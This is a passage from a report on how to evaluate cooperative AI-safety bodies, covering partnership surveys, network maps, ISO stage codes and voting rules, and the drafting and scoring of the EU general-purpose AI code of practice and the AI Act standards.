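Other surveys cover similar topics in plain statements. In the Wilder Foundation's *Wilder Collaboration Factors Inventory* (2025), members rate each statement from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement. Some of the statements cover whether member organisations invest the right amount of time, whether representatives can speak for their whole organisation, and whether they have time to consult colleagues before major decisions. *Sustainability via Active Garden Education* describes a project that used a version with 40 statements on 20 dimensions. The project's advisory board members completed the survey at the end of each one-year term, and the researchers averaged the members' scores.

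The consulting firm FSG offers a list of indicators instead of a scored survey. Its guide is for "collective impact" projects, in which organisations from different sectors commit to a common agenda on a complex problem. The guide's supplement, Preskill, Parkhurst and Splansky Juster's *Sample Questions, Outcomes, and Indicators*, lists several desired results for each evaluation question, and indicators for each result. For example, one question is how far the partners share a vision for change, and one desired result is that they have a common understanding of the problem. The indicators for this result include whether data inform that understanding and whether partners can explain the problem. FSG calls such results "outcomes", but in the results chain they belong to process.

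The next table matches sample items to the five qualities. It includes items from two other surveys, the Centre for Social Impact's *CHAT Survey Items* and the National Academy of Medicine's *Partnership Self-Assessment Tool Questionnaire*. The last column lists ways an evaluator of the cyber group could check the answers.

| Quality | Sample item | Source | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | "Partners regularly seek feedback and advice from one another" | Preskill and colleagues | Requests for advice between meetings |
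| Shared understanding | "Partners accurately describe the goals of the initiative" | Preskill and colleagues | Separate interviews with each member |
| Candour | Leaders create an environment in which members can voice differences of opinion | National Academy of Medicine | Objections in the minutes |
| Commitment | "The level of commitment among the collaboration participants is high" | Wilder Foundation | Working days delivered against days promised |
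| Capacity to act jointly | "Each partner's areas of responsibility are clear and understood" | Centre for Social Impact | Tasks that nobody owns |

An average score can hide a split in how much members trust each other. Suppose the eight organisations in the cyber group rate the statement "members trust each other" from 1 to 5. The average is 4.0 if everyone answers 4, but also if the four developers answer 5 and the other four organisations answer 3. In the second case, the developers may be mistaking their trust in each other for trust across the group. If the university laboratory and the security firm, which both answered 3, then stop attending and do not complete the next survey, the average rises to 4.3 although nobody has changed their mind. An evaluator should therefore publish the range, the results by interest category and the response rate, and also survey those who have left.

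Standard questions may also miss what matters in AI work. *Measuring partnership synergy and functioning* describes a sensible way to adapt them. Before surveying primary health care partnerships, the researchers studied two of them closely, removed questions that did not fit and added some on communication and the external environment. The cyber group might need a question on whether developers share test results that reflect badly on their own models. Such changes make the group's scores harder to compare with those of other groups.

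In the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Learning in Action*, Parkhurst and Preskill recommend evaluating process from the start, but they expect meaningful, measurable change within three to four years. A group therefore cannot indefinitely cite good relations as evidence of progress.

### Interviews, observation and network maps

Interviews are better than surveys at testing shared understanding, because members who agree that they "share a vision" may have different visions. An evaluator could ask each of the eight representatives separately what counts as a serious cyberattack. Suppose six describe damage to infrastructure and two describe large thefts of data. Then 16 of the 28 possible pairs agree, or 57 percent. Repeating the question after the members debate the definition would show whether the debate brought them closer.

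Observing meetings shows how members treat each other's objections. The observer lists each objection and follows it until the group changes the text, rejects the objection with a reason, or drops it. If the cyber group raises 20 objections, changes the text for nine and gives reasons for rejecting six, it has answered 75 percent of them. The other five need a closer look, since the members who raised them may have changed their minds or given up. However, members may be more polite, or less candid, when someone is taking notes on them.

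Network maps show which organisations work together. *Applying Social Network Analysis to Evaluate Implementation* describes a survey in which organisations involved in a Minnesota health project rated their links with each other on a six-level scale, from "no interaction at all" through networking, cooperation, coordination and coalition to collaboration. An evaluator can draw a line between two organisations if both report at least coordination, then calculate the network's density, which is the share of possible links that exist.

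Density is easy to misread because it doesn't show which organisations are linked. Suppose the cyber group has 12 of its 28 possible links, a density of 43 percent. Each organisation might work with three others across interest categories, but the same 12 links could form two closed groups of four, with the developers in one and everyone else in the other. The second pattern is more worrying. Ansell and Gash cite a survey of environmental groups in the San Francisco Bay Area in which close-knit cliques were less likely to favour collaboration with others.

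A map also does not show whether the project created the links. Visible Network Labs' *PARTNER Default Survey Questions* (2023) includes a question where respondents can say that a relationship began through the network's activities, or that it already existed and the network deepened it. The cyber group could claim credit for the first kind of relationship and partial credit for the second.

### An open standard for listing AI components

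*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of cooperation on an AI standard. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) lists the components of an AI system, such as its models and datasets, with their origin, licences and known risks. The working group formed in 2021 to extend SPDX, a standard for listing software components. It held weekly online meetings open to anyone and made decisions by consensus. The extension came out in April 2024 as part of SPDX 3.0.

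By May 2024 the group had held 82 meetings with 92 different participants, but only 20 had attended more than six. Several people who had shaped the first drafts left when their employers' priorities changed, while others joined later and made key contributions at particular stages. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that this irregular participation often left critical work unfinished and slowed progress. For this group, the share of assigned tasks completed and the number of critical tasks with a second person ready to take over would have been better indicators than a survey of trust. Such a survey might have missed the problem, because people can think well of each other and still abandon their tasks.

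The group responded by letting a rotating core group make decisions, while leaving contributions open to everyone. This improves continuity but concentrates power. An evaluator would want to know whether people outside the core group still felt they could change the text, since feeling excluded tends to weaken commitment.

Participants also disagreed constantly, often proposing to add, remove or reword fields (the individual pieces of information in the list) for vague or narrow reasons. To be included, a field had to be relevant to the standard's goals and possible to represent, and members had to agree that it was necessary. The group considered 103 candidate fields and ended up with 36. Rajbahadur and colleagues say that applying these criteria consistently greatly reduced friction. The criteria may well have helped the group reject weak proposals quickly, but the third required consensus,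 so it could not settle a real dispute over what was necessary.

### Harmony without difficult subjects

A group can get on well because it avoids the subjects on which its members disagree. Ansell and Gash report a common criticism that consensus rules lead to "least common denominator" results, which contain only what nobody opposes. They also warn that compulsory cooperation can disguise a lack of real commitment. The cyber group has agreed on five of its six sections, but if the missing section is the threshold, the group could be avoiding a disagreement. Its members might give each other excellent ratings because they never discuss the threshold. Small wins may make this worse if the group keeps choosing easy tasks to maintain the good mood.

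Leaving something out is not always avoidance, however. The AIBOM group created a single field for documented biases instead of listing every possible form of bias. It also postponed fields on configuration and deployment, which it found difficult to capture. Rajbahadur and colleagues defend this restraint by explaining that practitioners, who often did not have the information, had resisted early drafts with too much detail. Postponing the fields is easier to defend than omitting them without comment, because the group had a reason and has proposed them for the next version.

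An evaluator can test whether members are avoiding difficult subjects by asking them at the start which subjects they expect to be hardest, then checking the agendas and minutes for those subjects. If every member names the same subject, such as where to set a threshold, and it has not been on an agenda after a year, high trust scores should not reassure the funder.

### Conflict that improves the text

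Open conflict can be a good sign. In many of the successful cases that Ansell and Gash reviewed, the participants had strongly opposed interests but realised they could not reach their goals without each other. An indicator that treats fewer arguments or objections as progress would therefore underrate some groups that are doing well.

Outside criticism changed the AIBOM standard. At a conference in Vancouver, someone asked whether users could search fields such as energy consumption, and the group replaced free text with structured data. Discussions in Japan led the group to merge separate records of where models and data came from, because keeping them apart would have made adoption harder. During the public consultation, reviewers submitted 20 specific changes to the AI parts and the group accepted 16. This 80 percent acceptance rate shows that the group was open to changes, but it could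 also mean that reviewers proposed only minor ones. The Vancouver and Japan examples are stronger evidence because each connects a specific criticism to an improvement.

Conflict is less promising when members repeat the same objection without new evidence, attack each other's motives or take the dispute to another forum. An evaluator can distinguish these patterns by following objections through the minutes, but not by counting heated meetings alone.

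### Members who rate their own group

Members may rate their group generously because they like their colleagues, want to justify the time they have spent, or worry about losing funding if they give a low score. In *Exploring the success of an integrated primary care partnership*, steering committee members rated both the cooperation within their partnerships and the partnerships' success. Shared ambition averaged 3.49 out of 4 at both the start and the end, and success averaged 7.34 out of 10. The ratings may be accurate, but a cheerful member would give higher scores on both measures, which could make cooperation and success look more closely related than they are. A starting score of 3.49 also leaves little room to record an improvement.

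Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to be kind, but respondents still want to believe that their own work is going well. Questions about specific events leave less room for this bias. For example, the evaluator could ask the cyber group's members whether another developer has told them about an unfavourable test result in the past three months. The evaluator can also compare both sides of a relationship. If a developer describes its link with the university laboratory as "collaboration" and the laboratory calls it "networking", averaging their answers would hide the disagreement, which is the most interesting finding.

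The account of the AIBOM standard needs the same caution, because people who worked on the standard wrote it. Their admission that critical tasks went unfinished is fairly credible, since it does not flatter them. Their claim that the acceptance criteria reduced friction is weaker, because they do not report how long disputes lasted before and after the group began applying the criteria. An outside evaluator could find this out from the group's meetings, which it has recorded and published since April 2022.

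## Agreed plans, requirements and published standards

Years of meetings by the AIBOM group produced one extension to a published standard. A funder who counted documents would record a single output, the same as for a group that had published a two-page glossary. To distinguish the two groups' work, an evaluator has to look at how firmly each text binds its users, how much of the subject it settles, and whether it requires anyone to change what they do.

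### From agreed terms to a reference in law

Agreed definitions bind members least. Even if the invented cyber group agrees on what "serious cyberattack" means, its developers can still test whatever they like. A work plan binds members more because it commits them to write particular documents and often to supply people. For example, *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) requires two-thirds of the participating members who vote in an ISO or IEC committee to approve a new project. At least four or five of those in favour, depending on the committee's size, must also nominate experts to work on it.

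A draft contains actual requirements, but members can still rewrite or abandon them. After a text passes its final vote, ISO and IEC allow no more technical changes. Publication lets outsiders use the standard and write it into contracts, but they are not obliged to. A reference in law, such as the one to EN 18286 in the Official Journal, has the most force, even if the standard remains formally voluntary.

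In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe a similar path in the United States. Loose networks of industry experts converge on good safety practices, private standards bodies turn some of these into standards, and lawmakers may then incorporate the standards into regulation. Each step makes the practice more precise and easier for newcomers to adopt.

This order ranks outputs by force, not value. An agreed definition may do more good than a published standard that nobody uses, and a legislator can copy the definition into a statute without waiting for the rest.

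### ISO's stage codes

A project can spend years as a draft between the work plan and publication. ISO tracks its progress with numerical codes, which it designed for databases so that standards bodies could exchange project information, according to its *Harmonized Stage Code system (Edition 2)* (1999). The table combines the codes with the current rules.

| Code | Stage | Document | What happens |
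|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee explores a subject that may not be ready |
| 10 | Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start |
| 20 | Preparatory | Working draft | Experts write the first text |
| 30 | Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment until they reach consensus |
| 40 | Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote, over 12 weeks |
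| 50 | Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote again, over six weeks |
| 60 | Publication | International Standard | ISO or IEC corrects errors and publishes |

Codes 90 and 95 cover later review and withdrawal. Two more digits show the position within a stage. In ISO's *International harmonized stage codes*, 40.20 means that the enquiry vote has begun and 40.60 that it has closed. The project can then return to the committee (40.92), go to a second enquiry vote (40.93), be deleted (40.98), or move on to the approval stage (40.99). Under the current rules, a draft that passes and needs no technical changes skips the approval stage and goes straight to publication.

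If a progress report describes a standard as "70 percent complete", it may mean that the project has finished five of the seven stages, which is 71 percent. This doesn't show that 70 percent of the work is done, because the stages differ in length and difficulty, or that the standard has a 70 percent chance of publication. A project that has completed the enquiry stage may be weeks from publication, but one that has only closed its enquiry vote may be about to go back to the committee. For a whole programme, the same phrase may mean that seven of ten planned standards have been published, and the remaining three may be the hardest. An evaluator should quote each project's full stage code with its date, and list separately any project that has moved backwards.

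### Consensus and votes

At the end of the committee stage, the chair decides whether the participating members have reached consensus. ISO/IEC define this as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Opposition is sustained only if an important part of an interest concerned expresses it at minuted meetings and maintains it. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve such opposition. If they fail, they can record the objection and carry on, and the objectors can appeal. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds majority may be enough.

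A standard can therefore be "adopted by consensus" while every consumer group on the committee still objects, provided that the leaders did not consider those groups an important part of the interests concerned. An evaluator should ask for the minutes, which should show the objection.

At the enquiry and approval stages, a text passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons don't count. ISO points out that the limit on negative votes includes votes from countries that took no part in developing the text.

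Suppose 30 participating members vote and 21 of them, or 70 percent, are in favour, so the draft passes the first test. Ten other national bodies also vote, eight in favour and two against. That makes 11 negative votes out of 40, or 27.5 percent, and the draft fails. If one of the ten had voted yes instead of no, the negative share would have been exactly 25 percent and the draft would have passed. A draft with 70 percent support among participating members can therefore pass or fail, depending on the other votes.

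A failed vote is not always final either. ISO/IEC DIS 29500, a proposed standard for office documents, failed its vote in September 2007. National bodies then met to deal with the comments and had 30 days to change their votes. According to Quality Digest, 75 percent of participating members finally voted in favour and 14 percent of all national bodies voted against, so the text passed.

### Three measures that are better than a count

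A stage code shows how far a text has progressed but not what it contains. Counting texts does not measure content either, because committees can change the count without changing the substance. ISO and IEC, for example, allow a committee to split one project into several. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI went from 16 commitments in the third draft to 10 in the final text, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide, attributes the drop to merging commitments and moving technical content to annexes.

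Three ratios are more informative:

- Coverage = needed topics that the text settles / all needed topics
- Specificity = verdicts on which two assessors agree / all verdicts
- Stringency = cases in which a member would have to change / all cases

A case here is one requirement applied to one member, and a verdict is an assessor's decision on whether that member already meets it.

Coverage is measured against a list of needed topics, so somebody has to write the list before drafting starts. Otherwise members can raise their score by deciding that a difficult topic was never needed. A topic should not count as covered if it has only a heading with no requirement under it.

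Two assessors measure specificity by working separately from the same evidence. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in AI developers' safety frameworks, shows the effort involved. The researcher wrote a codebook, froze it, and used an AI model, Claude, for a first classification of 710 commitments. Three fresh runs followed, then a blind second review of the 249 disputed commitments, about 35 percent of the total. Two other Claude models classified a sample of fifty, and the researcher settled every dispute by hand. The procedure is worth copying, but models from the same developer may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people from, say, a regulator and a company.

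Measuring stringency requires a baseline. The cyber group could use a record from before its first meeting that lists the tests each developer already runs.

### Scoring two invented standards

Suppose a safety test needs to cover ten topics, and two groups each publish a standard for the same four developers. Standard A has one vague requirement on each topic, such as "take appropriate steps to test for cyber capability". Standard B has one precise requirement on each of only four topics, such as running a named set of 50 tasks before release. Two assessors check all four developers against every requirement, which gives 40 cases for A and 16 for B.

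| | Standard A | Standard B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10 of 10 topics (100%) | 4 of 10 topics (40%) |
| Specificity | 26 of 40 verdicts agree (65%) | 15 of 16 verdicts agree (94%) |
| Stringency, first assessor | 2 of 40 cases (5%) | 6 of 16 cases (38%) |
| Stringency, second assessor | 14 of 40 cases (35%) | 7 of 16 cases (44%) |
| Changes that both assessors find necessary | 1 | 6 |

The assessors' 65 percent agreement under Standard A is barely higher than chance would produce. The first assessor passes 95 percent of cases and the second passes 65 percent. If they assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still agree in 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35, or about 64 percent, of cases. The assessors therefore got almost no common guidance from the text of Standard A. Under Standard B, chance would produce about 52 percent agreement, far below the 94 percent observed.

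Vagueness also makes the stringency score unreliable. One assessor rates Standard A as nearly effortless and the other rates it as fairly demanding, and a developer will prefer the first reading. An evaluator should publish both scores, because their average of 20 percent would reflect neither assessor's view.

Standard A covers ten topics and Standard B covers four. But A produces only one change that both assessors would insist on, while B produces six, so a regulator who needed something to enforce next month would choose B. A committee planning its next three years might get more from A, because it could use the list of topics as an agenda. B's weakness is that a developer could meet all four of its requirements and still release a model that is dangerous in a way the standard doesn't cover.

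### Where outputs fit: the 2015 performance matrix

Coverage, specificity and stringency describe a text, which is only part of what a joint body achieves. In 2015, Emerson and Nabatchi, two of the three researchers behind the framework of engagement, motivation and capacity, proposed a broader matrix. It has three levels of performance (actions, outcomes and adaptation), and each is assessed for the participating organisations, the joint body and the target goal. The matrix below gives examples for the cyber group.

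| | Participating organisations | Joint body | Target goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | A developer assigns staff to the joint test | The group adopts a protocol | The agreed tasks cover the attacks the group wants to reduce |
| Outcomes | A developer finds dangerous capabilities earlier | Regulators accept the group as a credible authority | Serious attacks that use AI become rarer |
| Adaptation | A developer reorganises how it approves releases | The group replaces tasks that models have outgrown | Defences keep up with new kinds of attack |

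Agreed plans, requirements and published standards belong in the top row of the matrix, mostly in the middle cell. Emerson and Nabatchi illustrated the matrix with cooperation between the US Border Patrol and the agencies that manage public land along the Mexican border. A memorandum with shared rules on roads, infrastructure and law enforcement would be an output of the joint body. The liaison posts the Border Patrol created would go under the participating organisations.

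The bottom row is the most useful addition for AI, because a committee that publishes a cyber test and then disbands cannot replace tasks that become too easy for newer models. "Outcomes" in the matrix include effects on the target goal, which are classed as "impact" in the results chain. The two researchers also called these effects "impacts" in 2012, but changed the word because in evaluation "impact" implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

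Partners also have to agree on how to fill in the cells. Douglas and Ansell argue that partners need both good measures and routines for using them, such as a regular summit to review their joint performance. It is still uncertain whether such routines improve results. Waardenburg (2025) reviews research on performance management in collaborations and lists its effect on outcomes among the critical gaps in knowledge.

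### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) suits these measures because its successive drafts are public. The AI Act requires developers of such models to document them and respect copyright, and adds duties for models with "systemic risk", typically the most advanced. European standards bodies would normally fill in the details, but *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) explains that they would have taken too long. The code was meant to serve until their standards were ready.

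The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, invited participants on 30 July 2024. The Commission reported that the consultation drew almost 430 submissions and that nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September. They divided into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the assessment, technical mitigation and governance of systemic risk. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, because the code was mainly addressed to them. The other participants received only high-level minutes of these workshops.

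The drafting was led by thirteen independent experts whose role was to synthesise the submissions, whereas an ISO text has to pass a series of votes. The experts published drafts of the code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. The first draft alone received 354 written submissions.

In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024, the chairs called this feedback "extremely helpful, resulting in substantial changes". The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains the same words. The statement may well have been true both times, but an evaluator learns more about how much the feedback changed by comparing the texts.

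| Subject | Earlier draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable copyright opt-outs | Best efforts to comply | Must comply | Stronger |
| Records of serious incidents | Keep for three years | Keep for at least five years | Stronger |
| Protection of model weights | At least RAND's SL3 level, or equivalent | A security goal that the developer sets and justifies | Weaker |
| Published summaries of safety frameworks and model reports | Expected for each model | Not needed for models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one | Weaker |
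| Summary of copyright policy | Public summary needed | Public summary "encouraged" | Weaker |
| Whistleblowers | Provisions in the code | Reference to the existing EU directive | Largely dropped |

Most of these comparisons come from Freshfields. The whistleblower entry comes from Prović, who adds that the directive would probably not protect employees in the United States. The copyright summary uses Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* for the second draft and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* for the final wording.

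The second draft expected developers to check whether data obtained from third parties complied with copyright law. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to find out whether web crawlers had respected the usual opt-out signals when collecting the data, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. The language of the final text is generally firmer, but Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, notes that developers still need to make only "reasonable efforts" to ensure that creators can obtain certain information.

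Subtracting the number of changes that weakened requirements from the number that strengthened them would repeat the mistake of counting documents, because some changes matter more than others. Changing SL3 from a baseline to an optional reference point probably matters more than adding two years of incident records. SL3, from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, is the level of security needed to protect model weights against well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

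### Coverage, specificity and stringency of the code

By Prović's count, the AI Act requires roughly four kinds of measure for models with systemic risk: a safety framework, risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance. The code deals with all four, so it gets a full score on this coarse list. A longer list that included protection for whistleblowers outside the EU would produce a lower score, and critics of the code are likely to prefer a longer list.

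The commitments vary in specificity. Developers have to report serious incidents within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of harm, and two assessors with the same records would seldom disagree about whether a report was on time. They could easily disagree about whether a security goal is appropriate to a model, or whether a company has a "healthy risk culture", a phrase from Commitment 8, which covers who is responsible for managing risk. In October 2026, fifteen months after the final text, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis of that commitment. It found that Measure 8.1 most needed clarification and included a detailed checklist for it. That need suggests that assessors could have read the measure differently, although lawyers also write guides to clear texts. The checklist may make the code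 more specific even though the text is unchanged.

The code's stringency is harder to judge because few outsiders know exactly what the companies did before it. The required safety framework resembles policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, though the code adds details such as risk thresholds set in advance. Prović considers the code more prescriptive than earlier voluntary commitments. That seems to describe the text accurately, but Prović works for the AI Office, which oversaw the drafting.

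IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes an industry association that found the code overly prescriptive. It also quotes members of the European Parliament who objected to significant late changes and complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full text while Parliament was not consulted. Criticism from both sides does not show that the code is about right. The association compares the code with the obligations in the Act, while the lawmakers also compare it with earlier drafts. Neither comparison shows how many developers would have to change their practices.

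The code has more force than a published standard but less than a text referred to in law. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, but it does not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard does. The Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The signatures don't change the text's scores, and whether the signatories keep their commitments is a separate matter.

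### The Frontier Model Forum's publications

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading AI developers, has produced a different type of output. In a mid-2024 account of its early progress, it described five workstreams, covering biology, cyber risks, model security, safety evaluations and safety frameworks. By then it had published an issue brief on security and the first in a series of briefs on evaluation practices. It had also helped to set up a research fund of more than $10 million, which had completed a first round of proposals.

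Of these, only the briefs are outputs. The workstreams are process, and the money is an input to other people's research.

The briefs, which collect emerging good practice from workshops and interviews, also have less force than the EU code because nobody has to follow them. The five workstreams show which topics the members have begun to discuss, so counting them as coverage would overstate progress. The evaluation series addresses the right questions, such as how much testing is enough and how much of the method to disclose, but a brief is specific only if it answers them with a rule that an assessor could apply. Stringency is likely to be low by design, since the briefs record what leading developers already do.

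Most of the briefs would score badly as requirements, but that does not make them failures, because they are not requirements. A frank brief on what goes wrong in testing may give a standards committee the material it needs, so it is fairer to judge the briefs by whether they are used in later standards. The Forum's members had all made a firmer promise by signing the commitments announced at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which required each company to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025.

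### Does measuring outputs reward the lowest common denominator?

A group can score well by agreeing only to what all its members already do. Suppose the cyber group's developers each run at least 50 attack tasks before a release, and the group adopts a rule that requires ten. Coverage rises because the rule settles a topic, and specificity is perfect because any two assessors would reach the same verdict. But no developer has to change what it does, and a funder who looked only at these two measures would pay for more rules like it.

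The new rule scores zero on stringency, which shows the problem. The same calculation works for the SL3 baseline in the EU code. Suppose, for illustration, that four out of five developers did not meet SL3 in March 2025. The requirement in the third draft would then score 80 percent. The final text would score zero if all five could justify the protection they already had.

The procedures also do not always lead to the weakest text. An ISO committee can overrule sustained opposition, and a draft can pass with up to a quarter of the votes against it. The chairs of the EU code could in principle keep a requirement that every provider disliked. Groups that need unanimity, or whose members can leave, are more likely to end up with the weakest text.

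The stringency score has its own weaknesses. Members who expect an evaluation may understate their current practice, which makes any rule look demanding. Others may improve their practice in anticipation of the rule while the committee is still drafting it, so an evaluator who measures the baseline on publication day finds nothing left to change. Evaluators can partly correct for both problems by using published policies and test reports from before the first meeting. Pointless paperwork can also produce a high score, so someone still has to explain how each requirement would reduce harm.

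A rule with a low stringency score can still be useful. A commenter on the post by O'Keefe and colleagues, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, argued that standards seldom influence the leading developers. They usually help by spreading good practice to everyone else, which raises the minimum. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly describes the safety chapter of the EU code as a minimum standard of practice. If three of four developers already run a test and a new rule brings in the fourth, stringency is only 25 percent, but the fourth may be the one whose models most needed testing. An evaluator should therefore publish each developer's score beside the average, and include developers outside the group whom the rule is meant to reach.

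## Time taken as an indicator

A text that scores well on coverage, specificity and stringency can still come too late. If the invented cyber group agrees on a demanding protocol only after its developers have released three more generations of models, none of those models will have been tested under it. Outsiders can also check timing more easily than most other evidence, because standards bodies announce votes and publications even when they keep their minutes and drafts private.

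### Elapsed time, slippage and time in each stage

Elapsed time runs from the start of a piece of work to its completion or, if it is unfinished, to the date of the evaluation. The evaluator has to specify which events count as the start and the completion. The start could be the proposal, the committee's approval or the beginning of drafting, and the completion could be the final vote, publication or a reference in law. These choices can change the result by a year or more.

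Slippage is the actual completion date minus the planned one. Relative slippage is slippage divided by the planned duration. Suppose the cyber group starts on 1 April 2025, plans to adopt its protocol by 31 March 2027, and adopts it on 30 June 2027. The elapsed time is 27 months and the slippage is three months, or 12.5 percent of the planned 24 months.

Slippage measures a group against its own schedule, so a group that plans five years for a two-page glossary and takes five years has no slippage. Elapsed time shows that such a project was slow, but comparing elapsed times is fair only for documents of similar difficulty. To find where a project was delayed, an evaluator needs the time spent in each stage, which is easy to calculate from the dates attached to ISO's stage codes.

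### Work that is still open

The most common error in measuring time taken is to average only the finished work. Suppose a committee starts five work items on the same day. Two finish, after 24 and 30 months, and the other three are still open at 36 months. A progress report might well give the committee's typical time as 27 months, the average for the two finished items. But that average leaves out the three slowest items, each of which has already taken nine months longer.

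Counting the open items as if they had finished at 36 months raises the average to 32.4 months, which is still too low because they have further to go. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids the problem. It estimates the share of items still open after each length of time. Whenever an item finishes, the evaluator multiplies the previous share by

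1 − (items that finish at that time / items still open just before it)

| Month | Open just before | Finish | Calculation | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | | 100% |
| 24 | 5 | 1 | 1 × (1 − 1/5) | 80% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 × (1 − 1/4) | 60% |
| 36 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 × (1 − 0/3) | 60% |

The median is the time at which the share still open falls to 50 percent. The share has not fallen that far, so the median is more than 36 months.

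With five items that start together, simple counting would also give 60 percent. The multiplication is needed when items start at different times. If one of the three open items began only 26 months ago, it counts among the five open at month 24, but nobody knows yet whether it will still be open at month 30. That leaves three items under observation just before month 30, and the estimate becomes 0.8 × (1 − 1/3), or 53 percent.

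The method assumes that items with short records will go on to finish at the same rate as the others. This is false for cancelled items, which will never finish. It is better for an evaluator to keep them among the unfinished items and report them separately than to treat their records as cut short. If a committee cancels an item and registers it again, the item should keep its original start date.

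### The European standards for the AI Act

On 22 May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics, with a deadline of April 2025. Lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, so the joint committee, JTC 21, spent its first year working on standards for a law whose text could change. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The standards bodies reported significant delays to the Commission in September 2024. In April 2025, they expected to finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). That month, ETUC still hoped that drafts would enter public consultation one after another over the summer.

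On 23 June 2025, the European Commission replaced its request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). The new version kept the ten topics, required progress reports every three months instead of every six, and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days later. CEN and CENELEC had two months to submit an updated work plan, which left about a week to carry it out. They missed the August deadline as well, but observers learned almost nothing from that, because the two bodies had already said they would not finish before 2026.

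In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, then pass them to the working groups for final comments. A draft that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

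Lawmakers then postponed the date by which companies would need the standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties for high-risk AI systems should begin only once standards and other support were in place, so a slow committee could have delayed the law itself. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates. Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and education move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law move to 2 August 2028. JTC 21 is not solely responsible for the postponement, because the lawmakers also cited the late appointment of national authorities and the late arrival of other guidance, alongside the delay in preparing standards.

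EN 18286, which sets quality management requirements for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, was the first of the requested standards to be completed. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and announced its publication on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Official Journal published the reference to the standard on 14 October, and the Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es's *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

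### Status and coverage of the request

The other nine topics were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. The table combines the Commission's list with work items from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet dated July 2026, and with records from national standards bodies and a standards distributor.

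| Requested topic | Main European work item | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry; German comment period ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public draft; Slovenian edition dated 1 July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
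| Accuracy | prEN 18281, on computer vision only | In development |
| Robustness | No separate item among the major projects | Not clear |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry opened on 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Reference published on 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

Coverage is the share of needed topics that the texts settle. It is 10 percent (1 of 10 topics) if a topic counts only after the Official Journal has published a reference, and at least 40 percent if a public draft is enough. The second figure is useful to a company that wants to start preparing, but the two figures should have different names.

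Counting everything in JTC 21's catalogue would overstate progress on the requested standards, because most of the documents serve other needs. In July 2026 the committee had 18 published standards and 35 in development, so a report could truthfully claim that it had published 34 percent of its programme. But that programme includes a standard on the competence of AI ethicists and a report on environmentally sustainable AI. Even a document about the requested standards may not add to coverage. One draft report explains how they fit together, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative, with no requirements and no presumption of conformity.

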